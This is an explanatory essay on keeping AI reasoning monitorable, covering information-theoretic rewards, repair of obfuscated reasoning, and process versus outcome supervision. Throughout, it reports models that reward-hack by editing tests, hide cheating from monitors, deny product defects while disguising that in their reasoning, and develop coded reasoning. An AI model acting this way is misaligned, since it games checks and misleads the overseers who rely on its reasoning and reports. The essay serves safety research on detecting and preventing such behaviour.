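A blanket rule against grading reasoning would forbid rewarding it for what it reveals about the answer. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid, where appropriate, training the chain of thought "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum post about banning both such training and reasoning in internal numbers instead of words, gives the main reason for caution. Developers' risk reports currently rest on the argument that models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught, and that argument depends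 heavily on readable reasoning. Training that made reasoning more readable would serve the ban's purpose even though it broke the ban's terms. But if the training went wrong, it would damage the evidence that the risk reports rely on.

### Measuring what a reader learns

Suppose a coding model cheats in half of its attempts. Before reading the reasoning, a reader is as unsure about the next attempt as about a coin toss, which counts as one bit of uncertainty. Mutual information is the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces that uncertainty:

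I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, z is the reasoning, y is the output, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the output. The table covers 100 attempts, 50 of which involve cheating.

| What the model writes | Uncertainty left, bits | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of reasoning every time | 1 | 0 |
| A plan to cheat in 40 of the 50 cheats | 0.39 | 0.61 |
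| A plan to cheat in all 50 cheats | 0 | 1 |
| A plan to cheat in the 50 honest attempts only | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, 60 attempts contain no plan, and 10 of those cheat. That leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty in 60% of cases, or 0.39 bits on average. In the last row, a monitor that took the plans at face value would be wrong every time. This row shows that mutual information measures how well the reasoning predicts the output, regardless of what the words appear to mean.

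### A reward without labels or a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, turned this measure into a reward. In their main experiments, the model attempted each problem 16 times. For each attempt, they compare the probability of its output after its own reasoning with the average probability of that output after the reasoning from every attempt:

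r = ln p(y | x, z) − ln [average of p(y | x, z′) over all attempts]

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and the first attempt's output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero. The researchers also divide the reward by the length of the output, so that long outputs don't get larger rewards.

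The calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label the cheats, and the reward doesn't depend on a monitor that the model could learn to evade.

### Adding the reward to training against a monitor

In their first set of experiments, Anwar and colleagues added a penalty from a monitor that read the reasoning, because such penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating. They used three tasks with loopholes. In programming, the reward depended on two visible tests, and a third test was hidden. In difficult mathematics, any negative number passed as a right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and anything that compiled passed, even if it had no content. They encouraged cheating on the first two tasks with training examples or hints in the prompt.

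| Task | Reward | Attempts that cheat, % | Truly solved, % | Monitor's verdict correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | task | 95.7 | 3.3 | 92.5 |
| | task + monitor | 72.0 | 25.4 | 28.5 |
| | task + monitor + information | 11.9 | 71.2 | 88.9 |
| Mathematics | task | 99.1 | 0.6 | 31.9 |
| | task + monitor | 96.9 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| | task + monitor + information | 1.3 | 19.0 | 94.3 |
| Lean | task | 85.1 | 13.6 | 16.0 |
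| | task + monitor | 98.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| | task + monitor + information | 25.8 | 23.3 | 51.2 |

The information reward sharply reduced cheating on all three tasks. A model that openly plans a cheat loses reward from the monitor, and one that cheats after honest-looking reasoning tends to lose the information reward. An honest solution with a matching explanation can earn both rewards. When the researchers repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B, cheating also fell, from 97.6% with the monitor penalty to 18.4% with the information reward added.

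The monitor's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. When only 1.3% of attempts cheat, a monitor that cleared every attempt would be right 98.7% of the time, more than the 94.3% in the table. On the Lean task, it would be right 74% of the time, while the actual monitor was right 51%. As a more direct measure, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how much of the reasoning behind each output the trained model had written down. Compared with the monitor penalty alone, this rating rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in programming and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task, but barely changed in mathematics.

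Models trained on the true reward, with no loophole, solved 78% of the programming tasks, 24% of the mathematics problems and 34% of the Lean translations. The models in the table, including those trained with the information reward, solved fewer. The researchers also had to tune the information reward's strength for each model. When they set it too high, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote very simple reasoning and often broken code. Training needs no labels, but a developer needs them if they tune the strength by checking how often the model really cheats.

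### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, later used the information reward in a separate stage of training, without a task reward or a monitor, to try to repair reasoning that earlier training had damaged. They capped the reward for the most informative quarter of attempts so that training concentrated on the rest. They also limited how much the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning could change, to discourage the model from giving old phrases new private meanings.

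The limit uses the χ² divergence, which grows quickly when something unlikely becomes common. Suppose a line of reasoning used to lead to one program 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Shifting the split to 80% and 20% gives a divergence of 0.11, while swapping the original percentages gives 7.1. The researchers mostly set the limit between 0.4 and 1, averaged over outputs.

They damaged the first model, GPT-OSS-120B, by rewarding short reasoning on science questions. Its average monitorability rating, which combines how complete and how readable the reasoning is, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. With the looser limit, the repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. Anwar and colleagues say they recovered "most or all" of the lost monitorability, but the average recovery across all the compression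 experiments ranged from 12% to 79%. The run with the highest recovery gave up about two-thirds of the reduction in length.

They also checked whether the repair made the model better at altering its reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the test, in which a model may have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Compression had raised the model's length-corrected score from 3.2% to 6.1%. The repaired versions scored 6.0% and 7.0%, so the repair didn't fix this problem or clearly make it worse.

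The second was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to cheat while evading a monitor. The third was GPT-OSS-120B, which plays a customer-support agent in a set-up by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels. Training on invented documents taught it to deny known product defects. Training on further documents about a monitor led it to disguise this in its reasoning, although nobody had graded that reasoning.

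| | Damaged model | Repaired, with limit | Repaired, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts that cheat, % | 86.3 | 26.6 | 10.7 |
| Coding: cheats flagged, % | 1.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 |
| Coding: other attempts flagged, % | 2.9 | 3.9 | 20.1 |
| Coding: tasks truly solved, % | 11.2 | 48.6 | 20.7 |
| Support: defects denied, % | 55.6 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Support: denials flagged, % | 39.5 | 93.1 | – |

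The monitor still missed more than 60% of the coding model's remaining cheats with the limit in place. Without the limit, it caught more but raised five times as many false alarms, and the model solved far fewer tasks. Results for the support agent varied considerably between runs. The agent's average denial rate fell to 14% by step 500, then rose to 24.5% by step 700.

### Why did the models behave better?

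Both models became more honest, even though the reward doesn't distinguish honest work from cheating. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways in which a model's reasoning and output can come to match. In revelation, the model keeps cheating but starts saying so in its reasoning. In replacement, it switches to reasoning honestly and then doing honest work.

To find out which had happened, they gave the damaged model the repaired coding model's reasoning and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% with its own reasoning. The repaired model solved 48.2% from the same reasoning. The damaged model could therefore already turn honest reasoning into working code, and the repair mainly changed which reasoning the model wrote.

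Replacing cheating with honest work is a welcome side effect, but developers can't count on it. The researchers suspect that the coding model's earlier training had made open cheating rare, so honest work was the easiest way to make its reasoning and output agree. A model trained differently beforehand might learn to cheat openly instead. A monitor could catch open cheating more easily, but the model would be no safer without a monitor.

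### Models that nobody had damaged

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that they had not damaged first. They gave two monitors part of its reasoning about harmful requests and had them predict whether its reply would be safe. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe replies equally and would be 50% for guessing. On three sets of requests, the monitors' scores rose by 3 to 11 percentage points, from 61–68% to 66–75%. A probe of the model's activations improved too, which suggests that the training changed more than the wording.

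Undamaged GPT-OSS-120B gained much less. Its rating on science questions rose from 3.79 to 3.84, while its typical reasoning became 44% longer. In a test on ethical dilemmas, a smaller model's reasoning roughly doubled in length after 50 training steps and kept growing. The researchers chose step 50 for their results after seeing this growth. Developers who pay for every token would have a reason to shorten the reasoning again, and shortening it is how the first model lost its monitorability.

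Other groups are trying related methods. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that shortcuts and reward hacking in arithmetic and code repair became more visible after training that shaped how information passes through the reasoning. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose teaching a model to stop its internal computation early on easy words, which leaves less room for unseen reasoning.

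### Predicting the output without the motive

Reasoning can predict an output well and still omit what a monitor needs to know. Suppose a model writes one of four programs with equal probability. Two cheat and two don't, and one program of each kind has a loop. If the reasoning reveals only whether the program will have a loop, it provides one bit of information about the program but none about whether it cheats.

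Anwar and colleagues prove that the information about the output always splits in this way:

information about the output = information about cheating + information about everything else in the output

The reward raises the total, and training could do that entirely through the last term. The researchers show that if training only adds information to the reasoning, an ideal monitor can't become worse at detecting any property of the output and must become better at detecting at least one. They acknowledge that real training may also remove information.

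Motives are harder still, because they may not show in the output. A model that writes "I will delete the log file" and then deletes it has made its action perfectly predictable, whether it wanted to free up space or destroy evidence. The damaged support agent often reasoned similarly. In one example, it wrote that it should answer "no" if the company had published no advisory about the defect. That reasoning predicts the false answer and makes it look like routine procedure.

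The mathematics covers only properties of the output, and the researchers say it may not apply to monitoring a model's situational awareness or how it computes its answer. The reward would therefore do little to preserve the stray remark about wanting power that worried Redwood Research, because such a remark is rewarded only if it helps predict what the model does next.

### Can a model exploit the reward?

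OpenAI argues that ordinary RL teaches a reasoning model that its chain of thought is a private space where it won't be punished for its thoughts. The information reward doesn't punish thoughts either, but once a model has learned about this reward, it has an incentive to write reasoning that scores well.

The simplest way to game this reward would be to copy the answer into the reasoning. Copying earns little reward if every attempt gives the same answer, because the other attempts' reasoning then predicts that answer just as well. In the first set of experiments, copying increased greatly only on the Lean task, where 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete output, compared with none after training on the true reward. The model seems to have used its reasoning to write drafts. When the researchers removed the copied text on all three tasks, the monitor's accuracy changed by less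 than two percentage points.

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, would exploit the reward if told about it. They trained it on science questions for 500 steps with prompts that either described the reward in general terms or explained exactly how to exploit it. With the general description, 55% of the reasoning texts repeated the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under an ordinary prompt. A judge found a clear intention to game the reward in about 1% of attempts under each description. Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming made no meaningful difference to the mutual information, although their estimate of it was 26% higher with the general description than with the ordinary prompt.

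A model could also raise its score by varying its outputs in ways that tell a monitor nothing useful. For example, it might pick an arbitrary variable name in its reasoning and then use it in the code. The researchers looked for more varied outputs in the same test and found almost no change.

A more serious possibility is that the model develops a private code, because the reward depends on whether the model can use the reasoning, even if a human reader can't. The information reward did not reliably prevent hidden reasoning in an environment designed to encourage it, and one run developed a strongly coded style while failing at the task. The researchers suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, since that model couldn't use a code it didn't understand, but they haven't tested this. The later limit on changing what reasoning leads to should make new codes harder to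 develop, though it doesn't rule them out.

### From damaged test models to frontier models

Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model had 120 billion. Anwar and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their method works on monitoring failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

The frequency of the misbehaviour may matter as much as the size of the model. The damaged coding model cheated in 86% of its attempts, and the support agent denied 56% of known defects, so training had plenty of examples. The support agent's repair used about 45,000 attempts. If a model did something harmful once in 10,000 attempts, that many attempts would include only four or five cases. The reward might still improve reasoning in general, but it would rarely be applied to the reasoning that precedes the harmful act.

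Choosing the settings would also be harder. For the coding model, the researchers chose the χ² limit by checking how many cheats and honest attempts the monitor flagged during training. They could do this because hidden tests identified the cheats. They have not yet tested whether a repaired model stays monitorable when ordinary training resumes or when a monitor's penalty returns.

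## Is rewarding a valid step different in kind from penalising a bad intention?

Anwar and colleagues' information reward and OpenAI's penalty for stated plans both depended on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The information reward made the reasoning more useful to a monitor, while the penalty made it misleading. A reward for valid steps might resemble either one. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues call OpenAI's penalty "a form of process-based supervision", the same family of methods as rewarding valid steps, which Lightman and colleagues recommended in 2023. If the penalty and the reward work alike, OpenAI's 2025 result counts against the 2023 advice, but if they differ in kind, a developer could reward valid steps without grading stated intentions.

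### The cases side by side

In another experiment, Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, told models about loopholes in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them, but they learned to cheat anyway during RL. The model's reasoning matched its actions in a run without a KL penalty, but not in a run with one.

In the table, "unwanted behaviour" means wrong or empty steps in the mathematics studies, and cheating or deception in the others.

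| Case | What the score covered | Who or what gave it | Did the final reward still pay for the unwanted behaviour? | Weights updated? | What happened to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, RL with a PRM | correctness of steps | PRM | no final reward | yes | wrong steps stayed about as rare |
| Lightman and colleagues | correctness of steps | PRM | no RL | no | unchanged |
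| Gao and colleagues | correctness of steps, and the answer | PRM and a program | no | yes | padding |
| Cheng and colleagues, PRM alone | correctness of steps | PRM | no final reward | yes | plans without calculations, then greetings |
| Baker and colleagues | signs of a plan to cheat | GPT-4o | yes | yes | plans vanished, some cheating stayed |
| Ji and colleagues | signs of deception | a second model | yes | yes | deceptive reasoning fell, the gap in behaviour grew |
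| Yan and Hewitt | the output only | a program | yes | yes | kept to the official task |
| Golechha and colleagues | the result, plus a KL penalty in one run | the coding environment | yes | yes | misleading with the KL penalty, open without it |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, by accident | 1.5% of attempts, reasoning included | a grader model | not known | yes | no measured change |
| Claude Mythos Preview, by accident | about 8% of attempts by the first estimate, reasoning included | reward code | not known | yes | possibly harder to monitor |
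| Shao and colleagues | the finished proof | verifier | only for flaws the verifier missed | yes | not measured |
| Farquhar and colleagues, MONA | each action | an overseer | not across several steps | yes | no private reasoning, and no coded summaries |
| Anwar and colleagues | how well reasoning predicts output | the model's own probabilities | yes | yes | more informative, and less cheating |

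Apart from the two accidents, reasoning stopped matching behaviour only where the final reward still rewarded the behaviour. That reward was not enough by itself to cause the mismatch. OpenAI's baseline model earned reward for cheating and was still open about it in its reasoning, as was Golechha and colleagues' model without the KL penalty.

These cases can't show whether the kind of score matters, because the kind of task differs too. In all the rows where researchers scored steps for correctness, the task was mathematics and the model had little to conceal. In both rows where they penalised intentions, the tasks rewarded misbehaviour. Rewarding valid steps may look harmless only because of where researchers tried it, so the argument has to be based on how each kind of score works.

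### Why a false step is unlike a confession

A grader can see that 48 − 30 = 12 is wrong without knowing who wrote it or why, and can likewise check each step of reasoning about a document against the text. *GRACE* (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to reason over supplied material. With a reward for the task result alone, the smallest model got better at the task, but its steps strayed further from the material, and one judge's score for them fell from 67.7 to 63.6. For the two larger models, adding a reward for well-supported steps improved both the task results and the steps, compared with the task reward alone. In this benchmark, a "faithful" step is one that the material supports, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

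A stated intention is only evidence of what a model will do. If a model writes that it will skip a test, it probably will, but it can also skip the test without saying so. Baker and colleagues describe such statements as correlates of bad behaviour that are easier to read than the behaviour itself. Their experiment tested whether suppressing the statements would also suppress the behaviour. They also recall that in 1902 the government of Hanoi paid people for rat tails, and people began farming rats, so the tails were no longer good evidence of progress against the rats.

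In the baker's problem from the beginning, the baker has 48 rolls, sells 30 and packs the rest in bags of 6, so the right answer is 3 bags. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1. One developer adds 0.5 if the model gives a complete derivation in which every step is valid. Another developer subtracts 0.5 if a reader finds an intention to skip the work.

| Attempt | Answer check only | With a bonus for valid steps | With a penalty for the intention |
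|---|---|---|---|
| Sound working, answer 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 48 − 30 = 12, answer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'll just guess", answer 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "I'll just guess", answer 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the bonus, correcting the subtraction raises the reward from 0 to 1.5, and two-thirds of that gain comes from the answer. The step score and the answer check both reward the correction. The penalty does not address the subtraction error. It gives a model that guesses an incentive to hide the guess, but guessing is a poor strategy. If one guess in ten is right, a model that hides its guesses earns 0.1 on average, while a model that does the arithmetic properly earns close to 1.

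The correction helps because the model reads its own working before it answers, so a right remainder tends to lead to a right answer. Deleting a confession may not change what the model does next. Baker and colleagues give a reason to expect some effect, though. Once a model has written that it will try to skip some of the tests, skipping them becomes a more natural continuation than writing a real fix. If what a model writes affects its actions this strongly, it would cheat less without those words. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced cheating at first, but the model is still rewarded for skipping the tests.

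### A valid derivation written afterwards

The main objection is that a grader can check only whether the text looks valid, and that even a perfect check of validity would not show how the model got its answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out that a reward model has no access to the computation behind the text, so it cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a rationalisation written afterwards.

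Suppose the answer to the baker's problem has leaked into the prompt. A model that writes "the notes give 3, so the answer is 3" earns 1 for the correct answer but no bonus, because it gives no derivation. If it instead copies the 3 without saying so and writes three correct lines of arithmetic, it earns 1.5. The bonus trains the model to drop the admission, just as a penalty of 0.5 would, even though the developer only meant to reward correct arithmetic. A more accurate PRM wouldn't help, because all three lines are correct.

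*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* makes a similar objection to process-based supervision in general, calling the term "a sneaky equivocation between a plan and a hope". The plan is a way of training and using an AI that prints its steps, and the hope is that the printed steps are the only process that matters. In the post's example, the AI uses the unseen computation before the first printed step to plot an escape, then prints text meant to subvert the arrangement. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that written rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust.

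How much this matters depends on what the reader wants the derivation for. A sound proof establishes its conclusion however the writer found it, so a reader who only wants to know whether the baker fills three bags loses nothing if the model wrote the working after it had the answer. But a reader checking whether the model copies leaked answers would lose the evidence of where the answer came from.

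A recent system for reading charts shows how easily the two purposes run together. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) rewards derivations that resemble a reference derivation, so that people can audit them. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, compares sentences a and b and gives the score

s(a, b) = ½ × (1 + cos θ)

where θ is the angle between their vectors. Identical sentences score 1, and sentences with vectors at right angles still score 0.5. A sentence that misreads a bar as 84 instead of 48 would probably score nearly as well as the right one, so the system relies on separate rewards for the evidence and the answer to keep the figures correct. An auditor can compare the resulting derivation with the chart and find mistakes. But the resemblance score would be the same if the model had reached its answer in some other way and then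 written the expected steps.

Steps can also be true without contributing to the reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) gave small reasoning models a reward for each sentence that the supplied context supported, and the models started writing correct sentences that added no information. The paper then added a penalty that compares each sentence with the most similar one before it.

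A developer might go further and have the grader check whether each sentence helps to solve the problem. That would discourage padding, but it would also mark down a stray remark about wanting power, even though such a remark isn't a reasoning step and so isn't an invalid one. Redwood Research worried about losing this kind of evidence. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as correct when they scored solutions, and a reward built that way would put much less pressure on stray remarks.

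### When the bad step is "edit the test"

In mathematics, a grader can usually judge a step without considering its purpose. This is harder in a coding task. Suppose a function that reads dates fails a test, and the model can edit the tests. The model reasons that the test would pass if it expected the function's current output. This is true, so a grader that checks only truth and logic should approve the step, but a grader that also checks whether the step is a proper way to do the job should reject it.

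The table compares both graders with a penalty for stated plans to cheat. Passing the tests earns 1, and each bonus or penalty is worth 0.5. In the third row, the model discusses possible fixes and then changes the test without first saying it would. Baker and colleagues give a very similar example from their penalised model.

| Attempt | Tests only | Bonus for true steps | Bonus for true and proper steps | Penalty for a stated plan to cheat |
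|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a working fix | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Says it will edit the test, and does | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Discusses fixes, then edits the test | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Makes an error, and the fix fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grader that checks only truth gives the same reward whether or not the model admits to cheating, so it neither encourages nor discourages the admission. It also does nothing to stop the cheating, because editing the test earns a reward of 1.5 every time, while honest work earns an average of 0.3 if one attempt in five succeeds.

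The grader that rejects improper steps gives the silent cheat 0.5 more than the open one, the same gap that the penalty creates. In the three rows where the tests pass, the last two columns differ by a constant 0.5. RL algorithms commonly subtract a group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which removes any constant, so the bonus and the penalty would produce identical updates among attempts that pass. Under the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of silent over open cheating by e^(0.5/β), or about 148 when β is 0.1.

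So any difference in kind depends on whether the grader judges only truth and logic, not on whether it rewards or penalises. Graders often judge more than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines a process reward model (PRM) as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", and usefulness depends on a goal. If steps are labelled by their chance of leading to success, as in *Math-Shepherd*, editing the test would get a high score.

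The early safety case for process supervision also depended on grading more than logic. In 2023 OpenAI promised reasoning that people would endorse, and nobody would endorse a plan to edit the test. Anthropic expected developers to give negative feedback for deceptive steps. If developers reward only truth and logic, a model can admit a bad intention without being penalised, but they give up much of the safety benefit people hoped process supervision would bring. I think this is the strongest reason to doubt that a developer can have both that benefit and a model that still admits its bad intentions.

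### Changing what the final reward pays for

In the coding and leaked-answer examples, concealing the cheat earns more reward only because the cheat itself is rewarded. Baker and colleagues detected cheating by restoring the original tests and checking whether the code still passed. If a developer based the final reward on that check, both kinds of cheat in the table would fail it.

The bonus for proper steps would still leave the silent cheat with 0.5 and the open one with nothing, so the developer would also have to limit the bonus to attempts that pass. Both cheats would then receive zero, and training would no longer favour hiding. The drawback is that Liu and colleagues' method gets its advantage from rewarding sound early steps in failed attempts. The limit also works only for kinds of cheating the developer has thought to check for.

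Yan and Hewitt instead left the faulty reward in place and told the model what behaviour earned it. During training, they collected attempts that had earned different rewards and had a language model guess what the reward favoured. They tested the guesses in an untrained model's prompt, kept the one that most improved its reward, and trained with that description in the prompt. The models began to state the real objective, with reasoning such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On average, monitorability rose by 0.24 on one measure and 0.42 on the other, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

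The method did not require anyone to score the reasoning or know the fault in advance. The reward still favoured bad code, so the method makes misbehaviour easier to see without reducing the incentive for it. Its success also supports the view that how a model interprets its task matters a good deal. Models prompted to write good code reasoned about good code while producing bad code, and models whose prompt described the actual reward reasoned about that reward.

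### What the main authors think of process supervision

Baker and colleagues classify their penalty as process supervision because it scored reasoning as well as results. It fits their own definition only loosely, because they define process supervision as direct, fine-grained feedback on intermediate steps, and their reward used one verdict on the whole attempt. They conclude that the traditional view of process supervision as the safer method is "more complicated" than it seemed, but they do not reject it. They want developers to keep some outcome-based supervision so that models can reason freely, and they suggest applying process supervision to only part of the chain of thought. They leave weighing the drawbacks and benefits to future research.

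In their July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues say that rewarding valid steps might also make reasoning reflect a model's decisions less faithfully. They cite OpenAI's experiment as evidence, but that experiment penalised stated intentions, so the claim about valid steps is a reasonable conjecture. The leaked answer shows one way that rewarding valid steps could have this effect.

The same paper also warns against turning the conjecture into a fixed rule. It says it is "plausible, though far from clear" that some forms of process supervision could greatly improve alignment by changing how a model reasons. Process supervision might also help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. An unconditional commitment to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out such methods. The paper would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment, but a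 developer would have to measure both to know that it was making that trade. The Frontier Model Forum recommends published tests of how clear, coherent and faithful reasoning is, which would help measure monitorability.

Rohin Shah, like Ought in 2022, describes a spectrum between process-based and outcome-based RL. Feedback comes from someone's judgement of the work at one end and from results at the other. A bonus for valid steps and a penalty for bad intentions both rely on such judgement, so the spectrum doesn't distinguish them. It also doesn't specify whether the judge reads a model's private reasoning or, as MONA allows, only its actions. This explains how Shah can favour process-based RL and also be a senior author on a paper that warns about supervising the chain of thought.

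Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that developers can use either kind of feedback by itself but should not mix them. In the coding example, if only the tests are rewarded, an open cheat earns as much as a silent one, so the model has no reason to hide. With only the bonus for proper steps, a silent cheat earns 0.5, but so does honest work with sound reasoning, so cheating brings no advantage. When the developer adds the two rewards together, the silent cheat earns 1.5 and the open one earns 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same difficulty more mildly, listing "possible conflicting signals" among the weaknesses of hybrid rewards.

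Kokotajlo also expects that pure process supervision would produce less capable models, since it amounts to imitating a teacher. A reader of his post replied that a model trained to produce work its teacher approves of can surpass the teacher, because judging work is easier than doing it. The reader added that process supervision is safe by itself only if each step gets credit separately, as in MONA. Kokotajlo said both were good points.

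His rule seems too broad for mathematics. Several groups got their best accuracy by combining step scores with an answer check. They didn't measure openness, so their results don't refute him. But the problem he fears arises only when the final reward encourages something the step score discourages. There is little such conflict on ordinary problems when the answer check is sound and no answers have leaked, because the step score isn't meant to discourage correct answers.

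Another forum discussion distinguishes a method's effect on how faithful reasoning is from its effect on how readable it is, which people often confuse when they call a method safe. One participant argued that feedback on steps makes reasoning less faithful, because it rewards a certain kind of text whatever the outcome. Outcome feedback makes reasoning more faithful, because the model gains by using what it wrote, but it can also make reasoning harder to read if the model discovers strategies that people don't recognise. On this view, combining the two kinds of feedback adds a reason to disguise those strategies, and could make reasoning either more or less faithful.

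Some people would still grade reasoning for a few chosen properties. One commentator defends selecting for reasoning that people can understand and penalising a model that starts to use words in strange ways, preferably by imitation training instead of RL. The commentator would also select for reasoning that appears to consider the developer's written rules for the model. Testing for readability would not discourage the model from writing out a plan to cheat, because a plan in plain English would pass. But a test for whether the model seems to consider the rules would reward it for adding a paragraph about them before it cheats.
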